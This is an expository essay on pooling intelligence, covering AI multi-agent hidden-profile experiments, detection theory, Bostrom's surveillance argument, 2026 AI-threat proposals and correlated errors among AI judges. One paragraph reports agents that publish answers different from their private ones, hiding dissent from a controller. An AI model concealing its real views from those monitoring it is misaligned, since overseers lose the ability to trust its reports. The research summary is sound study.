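### AI agents with divided facts

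Li and colleagues tested 15 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. They ran every task ten times with each model. Each agent running on the model received the shared facts and one private fact, and the agents took turns writing messages before they voted. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent that had all the facts.

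The models' scores varied widely. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest after discussion, at 67.1 percent, but it scored 98.1 percent when given all the facts. Discussion did not improve the score of OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano. Models that reasoned better alone were not reliably better in groups.

In transcripts from the better groups, agents noticed when they had learned something ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked for more. Weaker groups agreed on a shared favorite before their members had shared their private facts. Similarly, Jane and Dave both sat through the June 2001 meeting without finding out what the other knew.

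The researchers also gave three of the tasks to people. They recruited 96 participants and had them discuss the problem by text in groups of four for up to 15 minutes.

| Share choosing correctly on three tasks | Facts divided, before discussion | Facts divided, after discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

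Discussion closed a little over half of the performance gap between having divided facts and having all of them for people, and about a third of it for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. GPT-4.1 was better than people at using a full set of facts but worse at getting one through conversation. Three tasks are too few to rank people and machines in general, but this result suggests that giving each agency its own AI and letting the AIs talk would not automatically solve the sharing problem.

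Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents generally did worse. Accuracy after discussion was 51.4 percent in groups of three, 32.1 percent in groups of four, 18.0 percent in groups of five, 28.3 percent in groups of six and 2.3 percent in groups of seven. Each group size had different tasks, and each size above four had only five, so some of the variation may reflect task difficulty.

One would also expect a decline because the instructions for generating the tasks required every private fact to be necessary. If each agent has an 80 percent chance of mentioning its fact, all the facts come out 51 percent of the time in a group of three (0.8³) but only 21 percent of the time in a group of seven (0.8⁷). A real plot may leave several clues that point to the same conclusion, in which case missing one would matter less.

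### Rules that bring the facts out

Li and colleagues tried several simple remedies with GPT-4.1 on the three tasks they also gave to people. Longer conversations did not reliably help: accuracy was 23.3 percent after 15 rounds and 13.3 percent after 20, a difference that could be chance. Telling the agents that others might hold different facts raised accuracy to 36.7 percent, and instructing them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent.

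Dissent helped some models and hurt others. When the researchers told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to argue against the rest, accuracy rose to 49.2 percent. The same instruction cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9 to 30.6 percent, apparently because its agents were already cooperating well.

The larger gains came from changing the procedure. The researchers tested three procedures on 18 tasks:

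- With a **secretary**, one agent summarized everything the others had disclosed after each round.
- Under the **exchange protocol**, agents spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts each and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. They then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before they voted.
- With **forced disclosure**, the system added everything an agent knew to its first message.

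| Accuracy on 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Forced disclosure nearly solved the problem, so these agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. GPT-4.1 gained little from the secretary, which could only summarize what agents had already mentioned. The exchange protocol achieved 86 percent of the gain from forced disclosure for GPT-4.1 and 68 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash. It also raised the score of a smaller model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, from 4.3 to 74.3 percent.

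The low starting accuracies make these gains look larger than they would usually be. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 55.0 percent on the full benchmark after ordinary discussion, more than three times its accuracy on the 18 tasks. GPT-4.1 reached 32.1 percent on the tasks for groups of four. The 18 tasks, 15 of them picked at random, may have been unusually hard, or the researchers may have run the comparison differently. A rise from about 32 to 80 percent is probably a fairer estimate of the protocol's benefit, and it would still be large.

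These results favor a system that copies relevant files automatically over a policy of telling officials to share them. They also show that a group can get much of the benefit of pooling all its facts even if no one holds them all from the start. That weakens the argument for a central store, at least when the agencies know what question they are trying to answer.

### Choosing who speaks next

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) went beyond a fixed protocol by building a controller that manages a discussion between AI agents without seeing their private facts. After each message, every agent reports the probability it assigns to each answer. The controller uses these probabilities and the transcript to estimate how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, and whether the last message added anything new.

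If the group is becoming confident without new evidence, the controller then asks the agent that disagrees most with the group to challenge the leading answer. If the discussion is going in circles, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a fact nobody has mentioned.

Across 12 models, the best version of the controller averaged 83 percent on HiddenBench tasks, compared with 26 percent when agents took turns. For 11 of the 12 models, at least one version matched or beat agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them.

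That result complicates the claim that full pooling works best. Much of the advantage came from weak models, which seem to perform poorly when they receive everything at once. The small model Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 36.9 percent with all the facts and 84.4 percent with the best controller. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the strongest models tested, improved only from 95.4 to 100 percent. The controlled groups also had several rounds to work on the problem, while the fully informed agents answered without discussion. Babu and colleagues did not test whether a fully informed agent would do as well with the same amount of time.

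On a second set of problems, about planning group travel, agents with all the facts averaged only 36.6 percent. Ordinary discussion between agents with divided facts reached 49.8 percent, and the best controller reached 66.8 percent. An AI model generated these problems, and they may be hard more because they require weighing many details than because they require finding a missing clue. The results still show that a system with every relevant record can miss the answer.

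Babu and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee that, at each round, the controller's proposed request has a chosen minimum probability, such as 90 percent, of being close to the best request available. "Best" is judged by a score for the state of the discussion, and the guarantee does not cover whether the final answer is correct.

The software also checks a request by trying the alternatives from the same point in the conversation and keeping only one. People cannot replay a meeting this way, so a human chair could use the rules but could not check requests as the software does.

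*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote both a private answer and one to publish to the group. Discussion helped less when agents kept their disagreement to themselves. A controller that reads only the published answers might mistake such a group for a united one.

### An AI facilitator for people

AI can also help people pool what they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three people choose between job candidates, with or without an AI facilitator. The facilitator summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute, and argued for another option when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It had no access to the right answer or the candidates' ratings.

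All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 percent of the groups without a facilitator and 56.5 percent of the groups with one. The result was the same whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

Better sharing explains only part of the gain. Groups had six private facts about the best candidate. On average they mentioned 1.7 without a facilitator, 1.9 with a private facilitator and 2.3 with a shared one. Only the improvement with a shared facilitator was statistically significant. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to agree on some candidate. The facilitator may therefore have helped partly by persuading the last member to join a correct majority. That is less useful to an intelligence agency than to a hiring committee, because the agency may need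 to hear from the person who disagrees.

Córdova and colleagues suggest that such a facilitator could help when people do not want to give an AI sensitive information. But the facilitator would still read whatever they wrote to each other. In a meeting about a terrorist suspect, participants would have to share secrets for the meeting to be useful, and the facilitator would see them.

### From puzzles to real defense

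Researchers chose the HiddenBench tasks to produce a large gap in accuracy between agents with all the facts and agents with divided facts. GPT-4.1 generated 200 candidate problems, and the researchers kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved when the facts were divided among them. They added eight others, five of them adapted from earlier research on people. The 80.7 percent accuracy of a fully informed agent therefore does not predict how often a central analyst would uncover a real plot. Many real cases may resemble the 143 rejected problems, in which pooling the facts was either not enough or not necessary.

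The experiments also use very few facts. The evacuation problem has 11, all relevant to the decision. The NCTC receives thousands of reports a day, so forced disclosure would leave its analysts roughly where they were before Flight 253. Under the exchange protocol, police who had to offer one or two relevant facts from a week's work would probably leave out the four stolen uniforms.

Participants in these experiments always know what question they have to answer. The village leaders choose among three destinations, and ELICIT players know that an attack is coming. On most days, intelligence analysts look at records of people who are planning nothing. The experiments don't include days like that, so they cannot show how often a group or a machine would detect a plot that did not exist.

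Confidence that an answer exists also changes how people search. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992) describes an experiment in which groups of students tried to solve a murder mystery. Of the groups told that the evidence was sufficient, 67 percent found the culprit, compared with 35 percent of those told it was insufficient, although the critical clues were the same. The groups that expected an answer paid more attention to those clues. Analysts seldom know whether they have enough evidence, so their position is closer to that of the groups told they had too little.

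The experiments measure the benefit of sharing information in a setting with none of the usual drawbacks. Nobody in the evacuation problem lies, whereas in real intelligence work an enemy can plant a false report or an informant can invent one, as Curveball did before the Iraq war. Forced disclosure would pass the false report to every agent in the first round. The village leaders also have no sources to protect and no laws against speaking, so full disclosure does them no harm.

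The HiddenBench results mostly describe models from 2025, and today's leading models may do considerably better. But the problem persisted in the newer models that Babu and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, was right 95.4 percent of the time when it had all the facts, but only 43.1 percent of the time after an ordinary discussion in which the facts were divided among the participants.

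## What detection theory predicts about pooling

Detection theory gives a way to calculate how many innocent people a search for plots would flag, which the hidden-profile experiments could not show. It also shows when agencies need to pool raw data and when a short message from each would work almost as well.

### Rare threats and false alarms

Suppose an agency is looking for 1,000 plotters among 100 million people with a detector that flags 99 percent of plotters and 1 percent of everyone else. The detector would flag 990 plotters and about a million innocent people, so only about 0.1 percent of its flags would be correct.

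Bayes' rule gives the general method for updating odds in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a plotter is than an innocent person to produce the evidence. For this detector it is 99 percent divided by 1 percent, or 99. The odds that a random person is a plotter are 1 to 99,999, and one flag raises them to about 1 to 1,010.

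Adding logarithms is often easier than multiplying ratios. In base-10 logarithms, the odds that a random person is a plotter start at −5, and zero means even odds. Each flag adds about 2, and each source that clears the person subtracts about 2. One flag brings the total to −3, two to −1, and three to +1, which means odds of about 10 to 1 that the person is a plotter.

| Independent sources that must all agree | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are correct |
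|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 999,990 | 0.1% |
| Two | 980 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Three | 970 | 100 | 91% |

This is the best theoretical argument for pooling. Three agencies whose separate lists are far too long to investigate could together produce a list of about 1,070 names, nearly all of them plotters. The combined list misses 30 plotters and a single detector misses ten, so the drawback is small.

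The result depends heavily on the base rate. If there were only ten plotters, three agreeing sources would still flag about 100 innocent people, and only 9 percent of the flags would be correct. Strom and colleagues found 86 terrorist plots against US targets in eleven years, so the lower base rate is probably more realistic for terrorism.

The European Union already screens travelers this way. Airlines send booking records to the authorities, whose software compares them with police databases and preset criteria. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that the system would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year even if it were 99.9 percent accurate. EU law requires a person to check every match before passing it on, but Wernick and colleagues object that neither the law nor the EU's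 highest court has addressed the base rate.

They also surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that the public would accept a false alarm rate of 14.7 percent in air travel. The estimate of 500,000 errors implies about 500 million passenger checks a year, so that rate would produce more than 70 million false alarms a year. The researchers suggest that Finns may accept such a high rate because they trust the authorities, but also that people may find it hard to consider harm to others.

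### When one source copies another

The table assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently, so that when one source flags an innocent person, the others are no more likely than usual to flag the same person.

A source that only copies another breaks this assumption. Once the first source has flagged someone, the copy will too, whether or not the person is a plotter, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds zero to the total. An analyst who mistook the copy for an independent source would put the chance that the person is a plotter at 9 percent, when it is still 0.1 percent. Analysts made a similar mistake before the Iraq war, when many reports repeated one defector's story.

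Occasional copying also makes flags much less accurate. Suppose the second agency copies the first in one case out of ten and reaches its own conclusion in the other nine. It then confirms 10.9 percent of the first agency's false alarms, whereas an independent agency would confirm 1 percent. The share of flags that are correct falls from 9 percent to 0.9 percent. The reviewer who checks a European passenger match has the same problem if she sees only the booking record that triggered it. To add much, she needs information the software did not have.

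### Sending verdicts instead of raw data

Agencies that cannot pool their raw files can each send a conclusion to a central decision-maker. Engineers call this decentralized detection, and it became an active field after *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended the classical theory to sensors in different places. The main application at the time was radar, where sending all the data was expensive.

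In theory, a center with all the raw data should never do worse than one that receives only summaries, because it could compute the same summaries itself and ignore everything else. *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007) describes summaries as suboptimal but adds that the first few bits usually contain most of the useful information.

If the agencies' observations are independent in the sense described above, the center may lose nothing by not seeing them. Tsitsiklis notes in his survey *Decentralized Detection* that each sensor can send the likelihoods it has calculated, and the center can then decide as well as if it had the original observations. For a question with two possible answers, each agency would send one number per suspect. An agency could report "+2" for a suspect and keep its informants' names and intercepted messages to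 itself. But it would need to know its own error rates, which few intelligence agencies can measure.

A plain yes or no costs more. Suppose a real threat slightly raises the reading that each agency takes, and the readings also vary at random along a bell curve, known as Gaussian noise. Each agency reports only whether its reading is above the middle of the curve. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2018), in *Asymptotically Optimal One-Bit Quantizer Design for Weak-signal Detection in Generalized Gaussian Noise*, give a formula for how much information survives. With a perfect connection it reduces to:

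information = f² / [F × (1 − F)]

Here f is the height of the noise curve at the agency's cutoff, and F is the share of the noise that falls below it. At the middle of a standard bell curve, f² is 1/(2π) and F is one half, which gives 2/π, or about 64 percent of the information in the raw reading. The center can make up the loss with about 1.57 (π/2) times as many agencies.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2013) checked this by simulation in *One-Bit Quantizer Design for Multisensor GLRT Fusion*. To detect a signal 80 percent of the time, they needed about 25 sensors that sent raw readings or about 40 that sent one bit each. They also tested a faulty connection that flipped one bit in five. With that many errors, 36 percent of the information in the one-bit messages survives, so the number of one-bit sensors required rises to about 111.

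The 64 percent figure is too high for security agencies, because it applies when each agency answers yes about half the time. An agency with a 1 percent false alarm rate sets its cutoff far out on the curve. By the same formula, its yes-or-no answer keeps only about 7 percent of the information in a weak signal, and the center would need 14 times as many agencies to make up for the loss. *Line Spectrum Estimation and Detection with Few-bit ADCs* (2023), a signal-processing paper, likewise found that losses grow quickly as the cutoff moves away from the middle.

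Finer scales recover most of the loss. With Gaussian noise, a four-point scale with well-placed cutoffs keeps about 88 percent of the information. Tsitsiklis reports that four or five possible messages sometimes bring performance very close to that of a fully central system. If the formula instead uses Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and more extreme errors, a yes-or-no report with a well-placed cutoff loses no information.

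### What each agency should report

The center often learns more by asking whether an agency's evidence points toward a plot than by asking for the agency's best guess. In the example with 1,000 plotters, an agency that has flagged someone should still conclude that he is almost certainly innocent, since the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in his favor. If the center asks "Is he a plotter?", every agency will correctly answer no about everyone, and the center will learn nothing. Tsitsiklis makes the general point that the best messages may be very poor if read as local decisions.

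Who reports to whom also matters. In a chain, each officer combines his own evidence with a yes or no from the officer below and sends a yes or no upward. With two officers, a chain does at least as well as having both report to a center that has no evidence of its own. But a single yes or no cannot carry a running total of the evidence. If there is a limit to how strong any one officer's evidence can be, the chance of a wrong final answer does not approach zero, however long the chain. When all officers report directly to a center, the chance of error falls exponentially as their number grows.

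This result counts against stovepipes more than against separate agencies, which could keep their own files and still avoid the problem by reporting to one place. Tsitsiklis also shows that when many similar sensors report on a question with two possible answers, the sensors can all use the same reporting rule with negligible loss. A government could therefore set a common reporting standard without taking over the agencies' data.

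### Clues that mean nothing alone

Adding up separate scores works when each agency's evidence is informative by itself. But some clues are informative only when combined. For example, a water company may know whether it sent a repair crew to the reservoir, and the police at the gate may know whether one arrived.

| | A crew arrived | No crew arrived |
|---|---|---|
| **The company sent a crew** | Normal | The crew is missing, and someone may have taken its van |
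| **The company sent no crew** | The visitors may be intruders | Normal |

There is a threat if and only if exactly one of the two facts is true. Suppose the company sends a crew on half of all days, and a threat occurs on one day in 1,000, equally often in each of the two ways. Knowing only that the company sent a crew, or only that a crew arrived, leaves the chance of a threat at 1 in 1,000. Both likelihood ratios are therefore 1 and their logarithms add up to zero, even though someone who sees both records can tell for certain whether there is a threat.

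If the company and the police send only their verdicts on whether there is a threat, both will report nothing unusual every day, and the center will miss every threat. Adding more agencies of the same kind would not help. Yet one bit from each is enough if the company reports whether it sent a crew and the police report whether a crew arrived. The verdicts fail because each office interprets its own record before anyone has compared the two.

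The company and the police can send the right facts only if someone has told them which facts matter. This is easy to arrange for a reservoir gate, but nobody knows what to ask for with a new kind of plot, so a system that can search the raw records has a real advantage there. Tsitsiklis shows that the design problem becomes much harder when observations depend on each other. Even with two sensors that each send a yes or no, finding the best reporting rules is then NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it.

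Most real clues, such as the stolen uniforms and the old water company van, probably fall between the two extremes. Each is slightly suspicious alone, but together they are much more suspicious than one would expect from their separate scores. It is uncertain how often plots depend on such combinations, though Strom and colleagues found few full investigations that began with one.

Searching for combinations also produces false alarms. If two agencies each hold a million records, comparing them means checking a trillion pairs. If chance makes one pair in a billion look suspicious, the search will produce 1,000 false matches. Combinations of three records would produce far more. Raw data helps most with clues that depend on combining records, but investigators need a way to rule out coincidences.

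### Screeners in sequence and in parallel

Organizations also have to decide how many people must agree before anyone acts. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied this question for economic projects. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval at every level, with a "polyarchy", in which any one of several units can approve it. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and an organization's structure affects how these errors combine.

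The same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose three independent screeners each miss 20 percent of plotters and flag 1 percent of innocent people.

| Who must raise the alarm | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One screener working alone | 20% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 3% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.0001% |

With parallel screeners, a plotter escapes only if all three miss him, which happens 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). Together, they raise almost three times as many false alarms as one screener would. A hierarchy nearly eliminates false alarms but misses almost half the plotters, because a mistake at any level stops a true warning.

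A hierarchy also requires fewer reviews. In a population of 100 million, its second screener sees only the million or so people the first one flagged, so the whole system needs about 101 million reviews. Parallel screeners need about 297 million because they must review everyone their colleagues cleared.

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz added committees to their analysis and asked how much agreement a committee should require. The answer depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on the resources further evaluation takes. With 1,000 plotters among 100 million people, letting any one screener raise the alarm would catch 96 more plotters than requiring two to agree. It would also flag 2.9 million more innocent people, or about 30,000 for each extra plotter. That might be acceptable if a flag leads to a second database search, but not if it leads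 to a police visit.

Parallel screening looks much worse if the screeners can fail together. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that some common cause, such as a false assumption or a gap in shared data, makes all three miss a plotter. In the other 95 percent of cases they make independent errors as before. The total miss rate is then:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.008) = 0.0576, or about 5.8 percent

That is seven times the earlier rate, though far below the 24 percent that one screener would miss under the same conditions. Hiring more screeners cannot reduce it below 5 percent. Training that halved each screener's own miss rate to 10 percent would lower it only to 5.1 percent, while halving the chance of a common failure would lower it to 3.3 percent.

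With several screeners, making them different therefore usually helps more than making each one slightly more accurate. Three copies of one AI model would share almost all their failures, and researchers have found that models from different companies share some errors too. However, a single central system with better evidence could beat all three screeners if it missed fewer than 5.8 percent of plotters, though arithmetic alone cannot show whether it would.

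### Coordination and independent judgment

*Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) applies organizational economics to the September 11 attacks and the mistaken belief that Iraq had kept its weapons of mass destruction, two failures that official commissions had investigated. The September 11 case suggests that agencies should coordinate more closely, and the Iraq case suggests that they should protect independent judgment, but a reform that strengthens one can weaken the other.

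The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* argues that the same people often demand both better communication and less groupthink, and that the 9/11 Commission's plan did not carefully analyze the conflict between these goals. The criticism is fair for the plan's main features, although Congress did require a process for alternative analysis in the 2004 reform act.

Suppose three analysts each have a 70 percent chance of judging a threat correctly. If they work independently and take a majority vote, they are right 78.4 percent of the time. If the second and third analysts hear the first one's opinion and adopt it, the group is right only 70 percent of the time. Their unanimous report will look more convincing than a split vote, even though it contains only one person's judgment.

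The analysts can share evidence without this loss if they exchange raw reports before they exchange conclusions. But the trade-off would remain, because a forged document that once misled one analyst could now mislead all three.

Having agencies judge threats independently also does nothing to coordinate their actions, as the clash between the FBI and the New York police in the Zazi case showed. One possible compromise is for several agencies to assess a threat separately while one of them directs the response.

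How a government should balance the two needs depends partly on which failures do more harm. McKee (2008), in *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures*, argues that the more serious failures came after September 11, when faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons allowed the Bush administration to order the invasion. If he is right, the reforms after September 11 gave too much weight to missed threats and too little to false alarms. But the right balance may differ between assessing foreign governments and screening travelers, because a false belief about a government can start a war, while a false alarm about one traveler usually means some extra questioning.

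### When attention is scarce or the enemy adapts

Most of these calculations assume the agencies share one goal, but real agencies also have their own interests. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015), a survey of organizational economics, distinguishes failures in which people do not want to serve the organization's interests from failures in which they lack the information to do so. Better reporting rules can help with missing information, but they do little if an agency benefits from exaggerating a threat or hiding a mistake.

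The calculations also assume that someone can investigate every flag. Suppose investigators can check only 10,000 people, using the earlier three sources that each catch 99 percent of plotters. If any one source can put someone on the list, it contains nearly all 1,000 plotters but also about three million innocent people. Investigators who picked names at random would find about three plotters. If all three sources had to agree, investigators could check everyone on the list and find about 970 plotters.

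A ranked list avoids most of this problem. Investigators could begin with the people all three sources flagged and continue until they ran out of time. Making the list requires someone to combine the agencies' scores, but not to see their underlying files.

Attention can also affect accuracy. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) points out that people usually extract only part of the relevant information because their time and effort are limited. A screener who catches 80 percent of plotters when she reads 50 files a day may catch a much smaller share when she reads 500. If pooling gives her many more files to read, the miss rates in the table no longer apply.

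*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that detectors' false positive rates had fallen only about tenfold in nearly twenty years, while the volume of data had grown by much more. Each false alarm still took up an analyst's time. AI could relieve the shortage of analysts' time by reviewing alarms first, as long as its mistakes differ from those of the detector that raised them.

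A hit rate measured on past plotters may not hold for future ones if they adapt. Suppose plotters learn to evade one of the three sources, so that it flags them no more often than it flags innocent people. Requiring all three sources to agree worked best against false alarms, but that rule would now catch about ten plotters out of 1,000, down from 970, because a plotter can escape by evading a single source.

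Requiring any two of the three would still catch about 980 plotters, but it would flag about 30,000 innocent people, compared with 100 under the stricter rule. A government that expects its enemies to study the system may have to accept those extra false alarms. Secrecy can delay enemies from learning how it works, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check the error rates, as Wernick and colleagues found with European passenger screening.

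The calculation with three parallel screeners treated the 5 percent chance of a common failure as bad luck that might affect any plotter. But plotters adapt, and one who discovers the shared weakness can exploit it every time, making all three screeners fail together.

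## The case for and against a central defensive AI

The reforms after 2001 gave analysts permission to open far more records than they had time to read. NCTC analysts had access to the reports on the Flight 253 bomber, and an FBI supervisor did not read the first lead on Nidal Hasan for nearly 50 days. Software that reads everything would remove the limit on reading time, which is the best reason to think AI could succeed where reorganization fell short.

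### What an AI could do that analysts cannot

Suppose one system receives every record that a state's police, vehicle registry and water company create. When the laundry reports four stolen uniforms, the system searches for other records connected with the water company and finds the sale of the van. It then checks whether the buyer runs a plumbing business and whether the company has a repair crew due at the reservoir. If it finds an innocent explanation, it drops the matter without telling any officer. Otherwise it alerts the police at the gate within minutes.

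The follow-up checks matter as much as the search. Large searches turn up many chance matches, and with older software, people would have had to investigate them all. An AI that could rule out most of these matches would make such searches practical, provided the records contain the necessary information.

Intelligence officials have asked for this kind of help. Christy Abizaid, then director of the NCTC, told an industry audience that there were "more and more dots every day" and that only technology could help her staff connect them, according to ODNI's *Intelligence Community Focuses on Partnerships at Intelligence Summit*. AFCEA's *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’*, an article for the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks, quotes Lieutenant Colonel Mark Bailey, who called AI a technical solution to stovepipes. He imagined a system in 2000 that linked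 Mohamed Atta's repeated entries into the United States to his suspicious contacts abroad. He wrote that it might not have given certainty but could have led officials to look more closely.

Bailey's example relies on hindsight, because he chose Atta knowing what Atta did. To test the system fairly, one would have to count how many other frequent travelers with dubious acquaintances it would have ranked as highly as Atta. Bailey himself warned about false positives and wanted people to review the results.

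More attention would also have helped little in cases where someone had already read the warning. Before October 7, for example, the Israeli colonel knew what his analyst's report said and dismissed it.

### Bostrom's argument for preventive monitoring

A more ambitious case for central monitoring is based on the threat of future weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would, by default, destroy the civilization that discovered it. In his "easy nukes" scenario, anyone can build a city-destroying weapon from common materials such as glass, metal and batteries.

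The argument then proceeds by elimination. Censorship fails because other people can rediscover the method, and restricting materials fails because they are everywhere. Deterrence fails because a few people would go ahead even if they were certain to be caught. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would. States would therefore have to watch everyone closely enough to stop an attack during preparation.

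He illustrates this with an extreme example, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to a human officer, who decides whether to ask questions or send police. He estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world economic output.

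Because plotters are rare, false alarms can still far outnumber correct detections. If one person in a million is a plotter, and two independent detectors each flag 99 percent of plotters and 1 percent of everyone else, both will flag about 102 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom thought the public might accept a similar ratio after several cities had been destroyed; he expected strong support for locking up a hundred innocent people per genuine plotter. But if one detector copied the other in a tenth of cases, both would flag about 1,100 innocent people for every plotter.

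Bostrom also argues that governments can't wait for the danger to appear, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a new method of mass destruction might spread within days. They could build the system early and leave it mostly unused. He concedes that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and he doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh such risks.

Bostrom's argument supports a Panopticon that would collect new facts about everybody, whereas the September 11 inquiries concerned facts that agencies already held. Dahl thinks the information needed to stop the next attack has probably not been collected. If he is right, that would support Bostrom's kind of monitoring more than a shared database. It would also support recruiting more informants, which is much less intrusive.

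### The proposals of 2026

Recent policy proposals are far more modest. They followed the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model's latest version, and access returned about two and a half weeks later. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) described the episode as a "pickup game" in which officials and companies made up the rules as they went along.

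Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center. AI companies see how customers try to misuse their models but lack secret intelligence about weapons programs. Intelligence agencies have the reverse problem. The center would let cleared staff from both sides compare what they know, starting with biological threats.

The legal barriers resemble those before 2001. A company that finds its model can help with weapons design may break export-control law by sharing the finding, so it has a reason to keep quiet. Hersman would give companies some legal protection and bar the government from using what they share to punish them. She would also keep identifiable user logs out of the center and separate the center from law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection. Her priority is filling gaps, not overall centralization.

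In *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino want ODNI to be the "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks. It would combine classified intelligence with what the Commerce Department's AI testing center learns from companies, then send warnings to the agencies that defend networks. Separately, they recommend using AI to find and repair weaknesses in federal networks. Cloud and AI companies would also form an exchange to detect and disrupt hostile AI agents.

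Both proposals are for hubs, run by people, that would share information on AI threats, and neither would create a single AI with power to act. The White House ordered a third hub, an information-sharing center for AI security, in 2025, but it was still under discussion in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

### What the US government has done so far

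The broadest recent US order on sharing data, the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (March 2025), has little to do with security threats. It required agencies to give designated officials full access to unclassified records so they could find waste, fraud and abuse, and "unfettered access" to data from state programs that receive federal money. For classified material, it required only a review of whether agencies were classifying too much.

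The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the order went against good data security practice and served the administration's deportation goals. Whether or not that charge is fair, data combined for one purpose is easy to use for another. The order also did not solve the practical problem. A year and a half later, Paul (2026) wrote in *On 9/11’s 25th anniversary, modernizing government starts with remembering our past* that federal agencies still struggled to share information.

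Intelligence agencies have so far used AI mostly to assist analysts. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the previous year, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He said AI tools would help draft judgments, check drafts against the agency's standards and identify trends, but would not "do the thinking for our analysts". The Defense Intelligence Agency also uses commercial AI tools to help its analysts rather than replace them, according to War Room (2026). At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, AI provides analysts with automated insights under human oversight, according to GovCIO Media.

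The CIA has used AI at least once to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis expects the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, with officers managing teams of AI agents. He gave no figures for accuracy, missed threats or false alarms, so these deployments show that the agencies find AI useful, but not that it improves their judgments.

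The agencies have also not pooled all their information for AI to read. Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA executive, told AFCEA that she did not think the intelligence agencies were ready to put their raw information into common systems. They worry about exposing sources, and FBI files contain information on Americans that the CIA should not normally see. The system advocates describe therefore does not yet exist in a form researchers could test.

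### When different models make the same mistake

A likely weakness of a central defensive AI is that models assigned to check each other may often make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is not strong evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models shared many errors even when different companies had built them.

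Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer invited the top quarter of applicants to interview. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error. But if one model rates a plotter as harmless, all the others could too.

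Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that choose the better of two answers. They converted the correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

independent judges = n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, ρ was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The table gives results for 400 pairs of answers. The open-weight models tested, which anyone can download, were small.

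| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
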